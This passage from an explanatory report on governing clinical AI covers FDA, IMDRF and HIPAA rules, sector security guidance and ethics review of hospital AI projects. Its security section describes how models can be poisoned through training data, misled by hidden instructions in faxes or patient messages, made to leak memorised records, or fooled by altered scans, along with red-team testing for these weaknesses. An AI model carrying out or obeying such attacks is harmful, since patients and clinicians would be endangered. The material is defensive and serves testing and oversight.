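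The FDA's advisers have also been divided on this. At a meeting reported by RAPS, some thought responsibility might lie with the health systems that deploy generative AI, and Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo argued that local governance probably matters more than national. Neither makers nor health systems can oversee these tools alone. The maker of the antibiotic tool can test a new version before release, but it may not know that one hospital has changed how it records allergies.

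The FDA had not settled these questions by 3 November, when *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency still planned to develop a policy. Covington warns that this could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance took years longer.

### An international draft for makers

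The IMDRF, the international group of device regulators, published a more detailed account of what makers should do in April 2026. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) is a draft that divides the life of an AI device into eight steps:

1. planning and design
2. data collection and management
3. model building and tuning
4. testing, including clinical evaluation
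5. deployment
6. operation and monitoring
7. evaluation of performance in real use
8. retirement of the product

The draft is useful on what makers should consider. For instance, a maker that builds on another company's language model should examine that company's credibility, how often it updates the model and how long it promises to support it. The maker should keep records that let it trace an error back to the data, and plan how to return to an earlier version. The IMDRF also expects makers to repeat some steps. If a device's performance drifts, the maker may need to return to planning and then retest the device, even if it does not change the model.

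But the steps are not specific enough to follow as a procedure. The IMDRF tells makers to set acceptance criteria and thresholds without suggesting any for a particular kind of device. It recommends red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses, but does not say how much testing is enough or what result should delay a launch. It says the document is neither regulation nor guidance, and mostly lists matters that are "important for manufacturers to consider".

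For devices that keep learning after release, the IMDRF gives the manufacturer primary responsibility for validating input data, but adds that users and hospitals "may also be involved" in practice. A hospital could read that as either a duty or an option.

The draft gives privacy less attention than safety. Makers should review local laws on privacy and consent, which the draft does not cover extensively. Its cybersecurity section mentions data theft but focuses on attacks that could physically harm someone, such as corrupting a model's training data. The draft also still cites the IMDRF's text on clinical evaluation, whose US version the FDA withdrew in January.

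A manufacturer with experienced staff could turn the draft into internal procedures by filling in the thresholds and names. A hospital would need to add much more, because the IMDRF wrote it for manufacturers.

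## Security testing of clinical AI under US device law and sector guidance

US law on ordinary cybersecurity is firmer than the IMDRF's draft. Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to show the FDA how they will keep the devices secure. This requirement applies only when a maker submits a product for review, and it doesn't cover hospitals, which have separate security duties under HIPAA.

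### What section 524B requires of makers

The statute applies to any "cyber device". FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains that such a device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The agency reads "can connect" broadly enough to include a device with a USB port, even if its maker never meant it to go online, because somebody could connect it anyway.

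The maker of a cyber device must give the FDA:

- a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, including a way to handle and disclose those that outside researchers report
- evidence of processes that keep the device and related systems reasonably secure, with regular patches for known problems and immediate ones for critical vulnerabilities
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product

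The list of components is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. A hospital with 300 kinds of connected device can then search the lists to see which devices contain that software.

Section 524B leaves out many devices. Most Class I devices reach the US market without a submission, so their makers do not have to give the FDA such a plan. Neither does the maker of a product under enforcement discretion who never files for review. A device that the FDA cleared before March 2023 comes under the section only if its maker later changes it enough to need a new submission. The FDA's guidance also covers devices that need no review, but for them it is only advice.

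### What the FDA expects to see

The guidance is dated 3 February 2026, but most of its content is older. The FDA issued it as a minor revision to match new quality management rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

The FDA recommends that makers start with threat modelling, which means mapping the whole system, working out what an attacker could do at each point and choosing defences. The maker should assume that the hospital's network is hostile and that an attacker there can alter, delete or repeat messages. For the relapse app, the map would include the patient's phone, the maker's servers and the link that carries alerts into hospital records. The FDA counts connections to hospital networks among the "related systems" that a maker must consider, so the maker can't treat that link as entirely the hospital's responsibility. However, a maker designs for a typical network and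 does not test the real one at each hospital.

Makers should also consider attacks that could harm many patients at once. The FDA's example is a ward where every bedside monitor restarts at the same moment and there are too few staff to watch all the patients.

Engineers can often estimate from past data how often a part will fail, but past data is little help in predicting when someone will attack a device. The FDA therefore judges security risks by how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. If a tester can exploit a weakness before launch, the agency expects real attackers to find it easier to exploit as the device ages.

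Penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, provides the most direct evidence. The maker's report should cover:

- who the testers were, how skilled they were and how independent of the developers
- what they tested, for how long and by what methods
- what they found

If an outside firm did the security testing, the FDA wants the firm's original report. The maker should justify each decision not to fix a finding and give a timetable for postponed fixes. After launch, it should repeat security tests at intervals that suit the risk, such as every year.

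The guidance sets no pass mark, and the amount of documentation needed depends on the risk. For example, an unconnected thermometer needs little documentation, while one that controls another device needs much more.

Hospitals see only part of this material. The FDA suggests that makers give users a list of the device's components, the network ports it uses, instructions for secure installation and the date security support will end. The penetration test report is not among the FDA's examples, so a hospital that wants it has to ask the maker.

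### Weaknesses that ordinary penetration tests can miss

The FDA applies its security objectives to devices that contain AI, but the types of test it lists are for software in general. Testers use these to find ways to break into a product or make it malfunction. An AI model can give dangerous answers even when the product's passwords, ports and code have no faults.

Corrupted training data is the hardest problem to find by penetration testing. Someone who can alter the records a model learns from can make it wrong in a chosen situation, and a faulty data feed can do similar damage by accident. A penetration tester might discover that outsiders can write to the training database, but usually wouldn't discover that someone did so a year ago, because the finished model runs normally. To find the damage, the maker needs records of where its data came from, checks that nobody has changed the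 data, and separate accuracy figures for different groups of patients, though a small enough effect could still escape notice.

Hidden instructions, which NHS England warns about in its guidance on AI scribes, are easier to test for if the testers know to look. In a hospital, these instructions could arrive in faxes, outside records or messages from patients. A conventional network test would miss them because the text arrives by a permitted route. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so testers have to repeat each attempt many times before they can conclude much from a failure to manipulate the model.

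A model can leak its training records in a similar way. Some models memorise passages and reproduce them, and an attacker can sometimes infer sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers. An ordinary test would catch an exposed database, but not a model that reveals a patient's details in answer to an ordinary-looking question. Specialist testers can try to extract records, though their failure would not prove that the model had memorised none. Knowing that the maker never trained the model on identifiable records is more reassuring. A maker that did use such records could have planted fake ones among them and checked whether the model repeated them.

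A subtly altered scan can also make imaging software miss a tumour. Makers already feed devices malformed files to see whether they crash, but those tests don't cover this weakness because an altered scan is a valid file.

A hospital should therefore first check the scope of any penetration test, because "annual testing" could mean that experts spent three weeks trying to mislead the model or only that someone scanned the web server.

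### The Coordinating Council's guide

The most detailed US advice on these weaknesses comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body through which hospitals, insurers, drug companies and device makers advise the government on threats to health care. Its cybersecurity group, which has almost 500 members, released its guide to governing AI security on 1 June (Health Sector Coordinating Council, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance*, 2026).

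The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) is voluntary. The Council uses "must" throughout, but it has no power over hospitals and asks each one to turn those statements into its own rules. The guide covers all kinds of AI, whether or not the product is a medical device.

Its most useful feature is a table that assigns each job to named roles. These are some of the entries, with "chief medical officer" standing also for the chief medical information officer where the Council allows either:

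| Job | Who does it | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a list of all AI in use | IT asset managers, the AI programme lead and the departments that use it | Chief information officer |
| Check a supplier before purchase | Security, compliance and data science staff | Chief information security officer |
| Attack higher-risk systems to find AI weaknesses | Security and data science staff | Chief information security officer |
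| Validate the system clinically | Clinical reviewers, data science and quality staff | Chief medical officer |
| Review suppliers' updates | IT, security and the department that uses the system | Chief information officer and chief information security officer |
| Switch the system off in an incident | Security and IT operations staff | Chief information security officer for security, chief medical officer for clinical safety |

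The list of AI systems has to include tools the hospital did not choose to buy, such as AI that a supplier adds to an existing product through an automatic update, or chatbots that staff use on their own phones. The hospital records what data each system uses, how independently it acts and which other systems it can change.

Before buying a tool, the hospital scores its risk and sends the supplier a questionnaire. The shortest version has 15 questions, including whether the supplier will train its model on patient data, what independent security tests found and whether staff can safely bypass the system. The Council wants contracts, even at small hospitals, to forbid the supplier from training on identifiable patient data without written permission.

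The Council recommends AI red teaming for high-risk and critical systems, in addition to conventional penetration testing. The testers try to plant hidden instructions, extract patient data, provoke harmful clinical advice and reach records the system should not open. They do this before launch, after every major change to the model and at least once a year.

If something goes wrong, the Council wants staff to take the system out of use, switch to a manual procedure and save a copy of the model and its logs before anyone repairs it. Staff should then work out which patients and decisions the system may have affected, and the hospital should retest the model before using it again. The Council also wants staff to practise the manual procedure every year, because clinicians who rely on a tool for long enough can lose the skill it replaced.

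Of the five questions, the guide answers those on steps and roles well. It also specifies who can stop a tool, which NHS England's checklist for scribes does not, and it lists several triggers for repeating the work. It is weaker on evidence. The Council's incident-response template lists an accuracy drop of more than "X%" as one sign of a failing model, and each hospital has to fill in the number. The guide also doesn't specify how many attempts a red team should make or which findings should block a launch.

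The Council also mislabels HIPAA's privacy and security rules as section 524B in one passage, though it describes the section correctly later on. A hospital that copied this error into its policy could confuse a supplier's duty to the FDA with its own duty to patients.

The full scheme is also difficult for small hospitals because it involves about a dozen senior roles and a monthly committee. The Council tells hospitals with fewer than 200 beds to give the work to existing committees and a part-time coordinator, who would still need enough expertise to judge a supplier's answers.

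### Who tests a model that the hospital only rents

Most hospitals will not own the models they use. The Council describes a clinical application whose language model comes from a second company, runs on a third company's computers, was trained on data that a fourth company processed, and connects to the hospital through a fifth.

In the Council's table of roles, the hospital's security staff test the model and its security chief is accountable for the result. That row does not list the supplier, even among those to consult. Elsewhere, the Council lets a hospital hire a specialist firm or require an independent report from the supplier. A hospital with few resources can rely mainly on the supplier's evidence and test only its own connections and the tool's resistance to hidden instructions.

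In practice, the hospital has to make sure that somebody tests the model, and the supplier will often choose the tester. This is sensible for the model itself, because hospitals using the same product don't each need to repeat the same tests, and few could do them well. But the supplier has a commercial interest in a narrow test and a favorable report, so the hospital needs to know how independent the testers were.

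Hospitals have more difficulty getting information from the developer of the underlying language model, because they usually have no contract with it. The Council asks suppliers to disclose which model they use and to pass security obligations on to their subcontractors, but it does not make anyone specifically responsible for obtaining the developer's test results. A supplier could provide an excellent report on its own application while knowing little about how the underlying model was trained.

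One of the Council's sample clauses gives a supplier 30 days to report a major change in its supply chain, such as a new underlying model, so the hospital might learn of the change only after it has happened. Another part of the guide calls for advance notice of updates that alter a model's behaviour. Hospitals should write the requirement for advance notice into the contract, along with the right to delay an update or return to the previous version.

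For a medical device, the hospital should also ask whether the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker update its model within agreed limits after sale. Such an update can be lawful and still make the hospital's last security test out of date.

In April, the Health Sector Coordinating Council published a companion guide on outside suppliers, announced in *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026). The guide has a longer questionnaire and more contract clauses, which help a hospital ask better questions but can't oblige suppliers to answer.

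### The delayed revision of the HIPAA Security Rule

Federal law could give hospitals more leverage. The HIPAA Security Rule already requires them and their contractors to assess the risks to electronic patient data and protect it. But the rule classes some safeguards as "addressable" rather than "required", so a hospital can decide that one is unreasonable in its circumstances, record why and use an alternative.

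In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much stricter version. According to the law firm Clark Hill, it would abolish the distinction between required and addressable safeguards and make organisations keep a full inventory of their technology. It would also require vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year. Contractors that handle patient data would have to verify in writing each year that their technical safeguards were in place. A hospital renting an AI model would then receive some evidence of the contractor's safeguards without having to negotiate for it, but an ordinary penetration test would still miss much of what can go wrong with the model.

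None of this is in force in December 2026. A year earlier, Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) told clients to prepare for a "transformational change", with the final rule due in May 2026. That date passed without a final rule, and McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has reclassified the revision as a "long-term action". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) takes the July 2027 date as a sign that the department still intends to finalise something. Clark Hill thinks the department may be reviewing the policy or narrowing the proposal.

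In November 2026, the department finalised changes to a different HIPAA rule, the Privacy Rule, to help providers coordinate care and to strengthen patients' rights over their information (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). Those changes took almost six years to go from proposal to final rule, so July 2027 may be optimistic for the Security Rule.

Even the stricter version would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming the standards or the sources, so hospitals would have to guess which ones apply. The Electronic Health Record Association, which represents companies that make patient-record systems, objects in its *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). It accepts that regulators want rules that outlast changes in technology, but points out that the department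 has named technical standards before, in its guidance on data breaches.

The association wants the rule to cite voluntary health-care security practices that the department already sponsors, which would settle what the rule's wording means. But the programme behind those practices has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its main documents in 2023, so the department would have to revive it first.

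### An antibiotic tool outside the device definition

The antibiotic tool from the previous section is not a device when it lists several drugs, but some security duties still apply. Suppose it uses a rented language model to read the patient's notes.

The FDA does not require the antibiotic tool's maker to provide a vulnerability plan, patches or a list of components. But if the same product also contains a function that is a device, the FDA expects the maker to consider whether an attacker could use the antibiotic tool to interfere with that function.

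The maker still has duties under HIPAA and consumer law, but they do not require it to show the hospital penetration test results. The hospital must include the tool in its own HIPAA risk analysis and needs the maker's evidence to do that properly.

How much evidence to demand depends on the tool's risk score. The Council uses five items, each worth up to three points. The hospital might score the tool like this:

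| Item | Points | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to patients | 2 | A poor choice could hurt someone, but the doctor sees alternatives |
| Influence on decisions | 2 | The list shapes what the doctor prescribes |
| Independence | 1 | The doctor approves every prescription |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 | The tool reads identifiable records |
| Risk of bias | 1 | It may work less well for some groups |

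The total is 8, the top of the medium band. At 9 the tool would be high-risk, and the Council would recommend red teaming and an independent penetration test that covers AI weaknesses. So one reviewer's opinion about harm could decide whether anyone tries to mislead the model before doctors use it. Elsewhere in the guide, the Council classes clinical decision support as high-risk. The hospital would be wise to do the same, because the tool reads letters and faxes from outside the hospital.

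The work then divides as follows:

| Evidence | Who must obtain it |
| --- | --- |
| The maker's penetration test, with the testers, scope, dates and unfixed findings | The hospital's security staff, from the maker |
| Results of attempts to mislead the model with hidden instructions | The hospital's security staff, from the maker |
| The components and the underlying language model | Purchasing and security staff, from the maker |
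| Where patient data goes, and whether anyone trains a model on it | The privacy officer, from the maker and its subcontractors |
| A test of the link between the tool and the patient records | The hospital's own IT and security staff |

The FDA's list of what a penetration test report should contain is a convenient standard to put in the contract, even though the FDA will never see this report.

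If the tool comes as part of a certified patient-record system, the hospital may get some help from another set of federal rules, which have required suppliers of such systems to disclose how decision-support tools work. The government proposed removing some of these requirements, but Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule of October 2026 was much less sweeping than the proposal. The hospital should ask its supplier which disclosures still apply, though they would not replace a security test.

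A small maker may reply that it has never paid for a penetration test. The hospital could then commission one with the maker's permission, perhaps sharing the cost with other customers, or limit the tool to structured data so that it never reads outside documents. If neither is possible and the remaining weakness could harm patients, the Council advises rejecting the tool, however useful doctors find it.

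## Ethics review: when a hospital's AI project counts as research

A hospital has to protect patient data and secure its systems however it classifies an AI project. Ethics review depends much more on the classification, because a research ethics committee normally has to approve a project only if it counts as research. Deciding whether it does can involve a lot of judgement, as a case from Brussels illustrates.

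### A language model in a Brussels hospital's records

In 2025 the university hospital Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc added a large language model to its electronic patient records. Its ethics committee had classed the project as a "practice study", so the hospital could start using the model without a formal clinical trial protocol. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the tool and its first months of use.

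It works like a chatbot inside the record system. When a doctor opens a patient's record and asks a question, the software collects the patient's basic data, up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, and up to 10 recent ones from other providers in the Brussels network. The model then writes an answer and lists its sources. It runs on the hospital's own server, so patient data stay inside the hospital.

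The project went through several other checks:

- The hospital consulted its data protection officer and completed a data protection impact assessment before deployment.
- Doctors from several specialties helped with the design and spent an hour reviewing the tool in a test environment.
- The medical directors jointly authorised its use.
- The hospital notified Belgium's medicines agency of an in-house medical device, meaning one that a hospital makes for its own use, and judged that it corresponded to Class IIa.

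The team began with a one-month pilot in which 28 senior doctors had 482 conversations with the tool. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up early. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information, summarise records and draft notes.

Griot and colleagues chose not to measure patients' outcomes or time saved, because they thought this would need a controlled study unsuited to a first deployment. Most of their evidence on quality comes from users' ratings. During the pilot, doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers (25 positively and 22 negatively), and after the roll-out, users rated fewer than 1%. These ratings are too few to show how often the tool is wrong, and Griot and colleagues suggest that hospitals may also need to check samples of conversations.

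The committee's classification is open to question. The hospital described the tool as optional and said it did not alter clinical decision-making, but a quarter of the pilot conversations were about possible diagnoses. In one, a doctor asked what might explain a patient's low oxygen level, and the model suggested tuberculosis. The team had not considered it and decided to check for it. This may well have been good for the patient, but the tool did influence care. Griot and colleagues do not explain the committee's reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether its members expected this kind of use.

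Researchers in Germany faced far more review for a project that did not affect anyone's treatment. *GDPR compliant collection of Therapist-Patient-Dialogues* (Mayer, Warikoo and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to record therapy sessions and look for links between patients' language and conditions such as suicide risk. The researchers sought approval from two ethics committees and needed each patient's consent and a data protection officer's agreement. They also had to explain that their software was not a medical device, because the study was exploratory and nobody would use the results in a clinic.

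Therapy recordings are unusually sensitive, which justifies some of the difference. But more review did not always lead to more openness with patients. The researchers concluded that the patients' information sheet should not mention suicide risk, in case patients thought their therapist considered them suicidal.

### How US law draws the line

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". OHRP, the federal office that oversees protections for human subjects, tells project teams to ask, in order, whether the work is research, whether it involves human subjects and whether it is exempt.

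Under guidance on quality improvement from HHS, the US health department, a hospital is not doing research if it adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks whether errors fall. A hospital that introduces an untested treatment may be doing research if it also wants to establish scientific evidence of how well the treatment works. A plan to publish does not determine whether a project is research.

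Many AI tools fall between these two examples. HealthDay (2026) reports on an analysis of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, in which researchers could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials. A hospital that buys one of the others may be introducing a tool whose effect on patients nobody has properly tested. Yet the hospital is more likely to need ethics review if it studies the results carefully than if it uses the tool without studying them. This rule makes sense for protecting people from researchers, but it gives a busy hospital a reason not to evaluate the tool closely.

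The FDA's rules depend instead on whether somebody is investigating a device. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defines an investigation as research with one or more subjects "to determine the safety or effectiveness of a device". The knowledge doesn't have to be useful elsewhere. UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* warns that even a minimal-risk study can involve an investigational device.

The two sets of rules also differ on de-identified data. According to NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (US agencies now use that term for AI), the Common Rule excludes research that uses only de-identified data, but the FDA's rules do not. NIH therefore says a team using machine learning to detect who might develop a disease needs review even if all the data are de-identified, and even while it is still training the model.

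Suppose a US hospital is interested in software that reads bedside monitors and warns of sepsis. Such software is very probably a device. The answers then depend on what the hospital does:

| What the hospital does | Common Rule | FDA rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains its own model on de-identified past records, to develop a method others can use | Research, but without human subjects, so no review | Needs review, on NIH's reading |
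| Tests its model on its own wards, purely to improve local care | Probably not research | Probably needs review, if the aim is to find out whether the device is safe or effective |
| Runs a federally funded study of nurses' workload, using an authorised product as a tool | Research with human subjects, so it needs review unless exempt | May not apply, because the study doesn't test the device |
| Buys an authorised product, uses it as labelled and audits the results | Usually not research | Usually no investigation |

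Some institutions interpret the FDA's rules differently from NIH. A 2024 presentation from UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, states that research on software that is a medical device cannot be exempt. But *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* says that early work on de-identified records generally qualifies for exempt or expedited review.

The FDA's definition of a "clinical investigation" could support either view. Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, define it as an experiment on a test article that involves at least one human subject and either requires a prior submission to the FDA or produces results intended for the agency. A team could argue that it isn't experimenting on a device while it is still building one. Two hospitals could therefore give different answers about the same model, so a team that relies on an exemption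 should get the decision in writing.

### When research on patient records is exempt

Under the Common Rule, researchers can often use existing records without full review. Under limited conditions, studies of coded records, in which a code replaces the patient's name, do not involve human subjects (HHS, 2018). The main condition is that the researchers cannot readily work out who the patients are.

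Even research on identifiable records can be exempt. *Recommendations on the Interpretation and Application of §_.104(d)(4), the "HIPAA Exemption"*, by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, discusses an exemption that the government added in 2017. It covers some secondary research, meaning research on information collected for another purpose, where HIPAA already governs the data. HIPAA still usually requires either the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board or privacy board, so a board may check the privacy risks but not the science.

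A middle route, called expedited review, allows the board's chair or one designated member to approve a minimal-risk study without a full meeting.

The exemptions rely on a distinction between identifiable and non-identifiable records, which AI weakens. CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review* quotes the same advisory committee's view that AI research can "expose the limits of the traditional concept of identifiability". Weatherhead and colleagues' simulation of chatbot conversations supports this view, since a few ordinary facts were often enough to single out a patient.

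### From old records to routine use

A committee's involvement usually changes as a model gets closer to patients. If the hospital builds the sepsis model itself, it might go through four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Is a committee normally involved? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective development | The team trains the model on past records | Often only to confirm an exemption or give expedited review |
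| Silent running | The model scores current patients, but clinicians don't see the scores | Yes, if the hospital treats the test as research |
| Pilot | Some clinicians see the warnings and can act on them | Yes for a study of an unproven tool, but often not if the hospital calls it quality improvement |
| Routine use | The whole hospital uses the model | Normally not |

In the first stage, a committee mostly checks the data. The checks in the orthopaedic guide cover how well the team has removed identifying details, how it secures the records and what it will do about incidental findings, such as a tumour nobody had noticed in an old scan.

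Silent running is the same kind of test as the shadow deployment in the FDA's discussion paper. It can reveal, for example, that the sepsis model depends on a blood result that the laboratory delivers too late. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist for such trials. A review led by the university's researchers found that some trials used measures with little clinical value, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The international project CANAIRI is drafting guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

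Even a careful trial can produce results that are hard to interpret. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a test of a model that reads kidney ultrasounds for signs of obstruction. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient went on to have surgery, but surgeons differ on when to operate. The sepsis model would have a similar problem, because doctors don't always agree on who has sepsis.

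During a silent trial, the model may correctly flag a patient whom staff have overlooked, but by design nobody will see the warning. A technical team could easily miss this ethical problem, but an ethics committee can ask before the trial whether someone should check the most urgent scores in time to help.

Whether a project is labelled research matters most at the pilot stage, because that is when the tool starts to affect care. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a US health system that gave an AI scribe to a small group of non-physician clinicians. The pilot's governance team of lawyers, senior doctors and other managers did not seek ethics review. The team reasoned that the pilot was meant to assess workflow and address a trade union's concerns, not to produce generalisable knowledge. An existing committee in the organisation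 gave guidance on consent and privacy.

Their conclusion is reasonable for a scribe that clinicians had already tried elsewhere in the organisation. But the people running the pilot themselves decided that it needed no outside approval. A hospital could avoid this by having a review board member confirm each such decision in writing, which would take little time for a simple case.

Once a tool is in routine use, the hospital's managers and clinicians are normally responsible for it. At Saint-Luc, staff test each new model on medical exam questions and internal tasks. Selected doctors then try it for a fixed period before the hospital releases or rejects it. Repeating the technical checks for each new model is sensible, but Griot and colleagues do not say when, if ever, the project would return to the ethics committee. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence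 of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

### Staged frameworks and checklists

Several groups have proposed review in stages, so that a committee does not have to judge a whole project at the start. McCradden and colleagues suggested three stages for researchers: data exploration, silent evaluation and a prospective clinical study. A South Korean proposal, *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research*, has six, beginning with a preliminary ethics review and ending with monitoring after deployment.

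Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, offer the most detailed version for the committees themselves. Researchers first state what the AI does, whom it is for, where it will operate and which decisions nobody may base on it. The board then reviews the project in three stages:

1. **Discovery.** The model learns from existing data. The board checks consent, the scientific basis and whether the data represent the patients the tool is for. Researchers may not yet claim that the tool helps in practice.
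2. **Validation.** People examine the model's outputs but do not act on them. The board decides whether the software is a medical device, reviews its accuracy for different groups and sets controls that keep its outputs out of patients' records.
3. **Real-world study.** The outputs influence care. The board requires a way for staff to override the tool, openness with participants, a monitoring plan and a plan for switching the tool off.

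The monitoring plan has to specify what the team will measure, how often, who will act on the results and which thresholds will lead to a change or suspension. For the sepsis model, the plan might name a doctor to review missed cases every month and set a limit above which the warnings stop. Such a plan would answer most of the five questions, though the research team still has to choose the numbers and justify them.

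The framework covers only projects that reach a review board. The board for the US scribe pilot would not have used it. When a study ends and the hospital adopts the tool, the hospital's own governance bodies take over all responsibility. Eto and colleagues expect the research team to hand over training materials, monitoring plans and procedures for reporting harm, but a hospital without such a body would have no one to receive them.

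Boards can also use shorter aids. In 2021, Eto published a checklist for reviewing AI research and a decision tree for exemptions. PRIM&R's *Establishing a Clear Pathway for IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* recommended both to the professional society's members. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, tried a set of extra questions for researchers. Eto and colleagues object that the questions require researchers to describe an AI system's transparency but give reviewers no guidance on what a good answer would be.

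There is little evidence that any of these aids changes what boards decide. Reviewers in the Veterans Affairs pilot found AI projects easier to assess, but Eto and colleagues note that the pilot did not show different review outcomes or better protection for participants.

The same criticism applies to their own framework. They presented it at more than 28 institutions and conferences, and report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it. Reviewers said they felt more confident. Boards clearly wanted help, but greater confidence is useful only if their decisions also improve. Researchers could test whether they do by giving the same invented projects to boards with and without the framework, and comparing which problems the boards find and which projects they approve.

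### Training reviewers on an invented chest X-ray system

A checklist is of limited use to a reviewer who cannot judge the answers. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) describe a three-hour course they designed for ethics committee members, engineers, policymakers and students. Participants work in small groups on a fictional project. They identify its most serious problems, link them to seven EU requirements for trustworthy AI, and choose up to eight remedies from a list of 119. They also look for conflicts between the requirements.

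One exercise is about software that reads chest X-rays in a group of European hospitals. If the software is more than 95% confident that an X-ray is normal, it drafts a report that the radiologist can accept with one click. The radiologist sees the draft and the confidence score, but no explanation based on the image. The hospitals expect to handle up to 40% of reports this way.

Of 1,000 X-rays, 400 could go through the fast route. Even if the confidence scores are accurate, almost 20 of those 400 could show an abnormality that the draft leaves out.

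The project's existing safeguard would not catch these cases. After a radiologist signs a report, the software compares the report with its own interpretation and sends it for a second review if the two differ greatly. A radiologist who accepts the draft with one click has signed the software's interpretation, so the comparison finds no difference. A group might therefore propose that a second radiologist read a random sample of the fast reports without seeing the draft. That would take some of the time the hospitals hope to save, and managers in the exercise are already discussing fewer second reviews.

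Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven sessions between April and October 2026 with 432 people, including 62 members of research ethics committees. They did not measure what participants learned. Their informal observations are still useful:

- Participants noticed problems easily but had trouble turning them into practical measures.
- Reviewers often wanted to impose dozens of measures at once, which is why the exercise allows only eight.
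- People with legal training quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical safety.

The last observation suggests that a committee's view of an AI project depends partly on who its members are. The course leaves disagreements open and concentrates on improving a project, although participants may argue for abandoning it. A real committee has to decide, and nobody has tested whether the course helps with that.

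Critics of ethics checklists say people can tick every box without thinking about the particular case. Prégent and Grinbaum reply that their checklist is deliberately incomplete and that groups have to discuss and defend their choices. This is a fair defence of the course, but a committee member who later uses the checklist alone, with ten other applications to read, may well fill it in without much thought.

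### The case against giving committees more to do

Some people think research ethics committees should stay out of routine care altogether, partly because US research rules give them no mandate there. Under the Common Rule, committees also should not count among a study's risks the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. But Eto and colleagues argue that AI shifts risk from the people in a study to the much larger population later affected by the tool's decisions.

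Expertise is another problem. Eto and colleagues acknowledge that boards often struggle to keep up with AI, and few members could judge whether a sepsis model's training data were adequate. Extra reviews would also take boards' time away from riskier research and could delay useful tools.

*Clinical deployment environments*, a 2022 article, raises a deeper objection to using research methods for local software. It argues that an algorithm can be valuable in one hospital without working in the next, so the algorithm need not produce general knowledge. Unlike a drug, an algorithm also has no fixed form that anyone can declare effective once and for all. Hospitals therefore need rapid, continuous evaluation, which a committee that meets monthly is poorly suited to provide.

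Supporters of wider review can answer some of these objections. Federal rules set a minimum, so a hospital may ask its committee to review more than the law requires. Committees can bring in outside specialists, as they do for other technical subjects. Leaving the judgment to clinicians who build their own tools is often worse, because they have good reasons to want the project to go ahead and, as Eto and colleagues warn, may know little about software validation.

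The objections to ethics committee review are convincing for tools in routine use. No committee could have followed Saint-Luc's 14,910 conversations, and its members would have had no special skill in spotting the errors. Such tools need oversight from people who understand software and can act between meetings, and some hospitals have set up separate boards for this. The objections are much weaker for the decision on whether a project is research. That decision takes little knowledge of machine learning, and a committee knows the rules better than most project teams do.

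## The Mayo Clinic's review board for software built in-house

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group based in Rochester, Minnesota, set up a separate board of this kind in 2022 to review software that its own staff build. A hospital that buys a tool can ask the supplier for test results and write duties into the contract, but a hospital that builds one has to produce the evidence itself, and often no regulator asks to see it. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), internally developed models frequently fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

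### What the existing committees missed

Loufek, Vidal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions* why Mayo thought its existing committees were not enough. Hospitals typically have privacy and security staff for shared infrastructure, a research ethics committee for studies, and a process for checking products from outside suppliers. Each works well within its own remit, but none follows a tool built in-house through its whole life.

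Software built in-house can easily enter routine care without the ethics committee or the purchasing department reviewing that use. For example, the ethics committee may approve a study in which a team builds a model, but its role normally ends when the study does. If doctors then start using the model in routine care, the purchasing department won't check it, because nobody has bought anything.

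Mayo added a Software as a Medical Device Review Board and left its other committees in place. Despite the board's name, most of the tools that staff propose turn out not to be medical devices. Its members come from clinical practice, law, business operations, research and engineering. Most voting members are practising physicians, in fields such as radiology, cardiology and neurology. Nine members wrote the paper and thank ten others by name, so the board probably has about 19.

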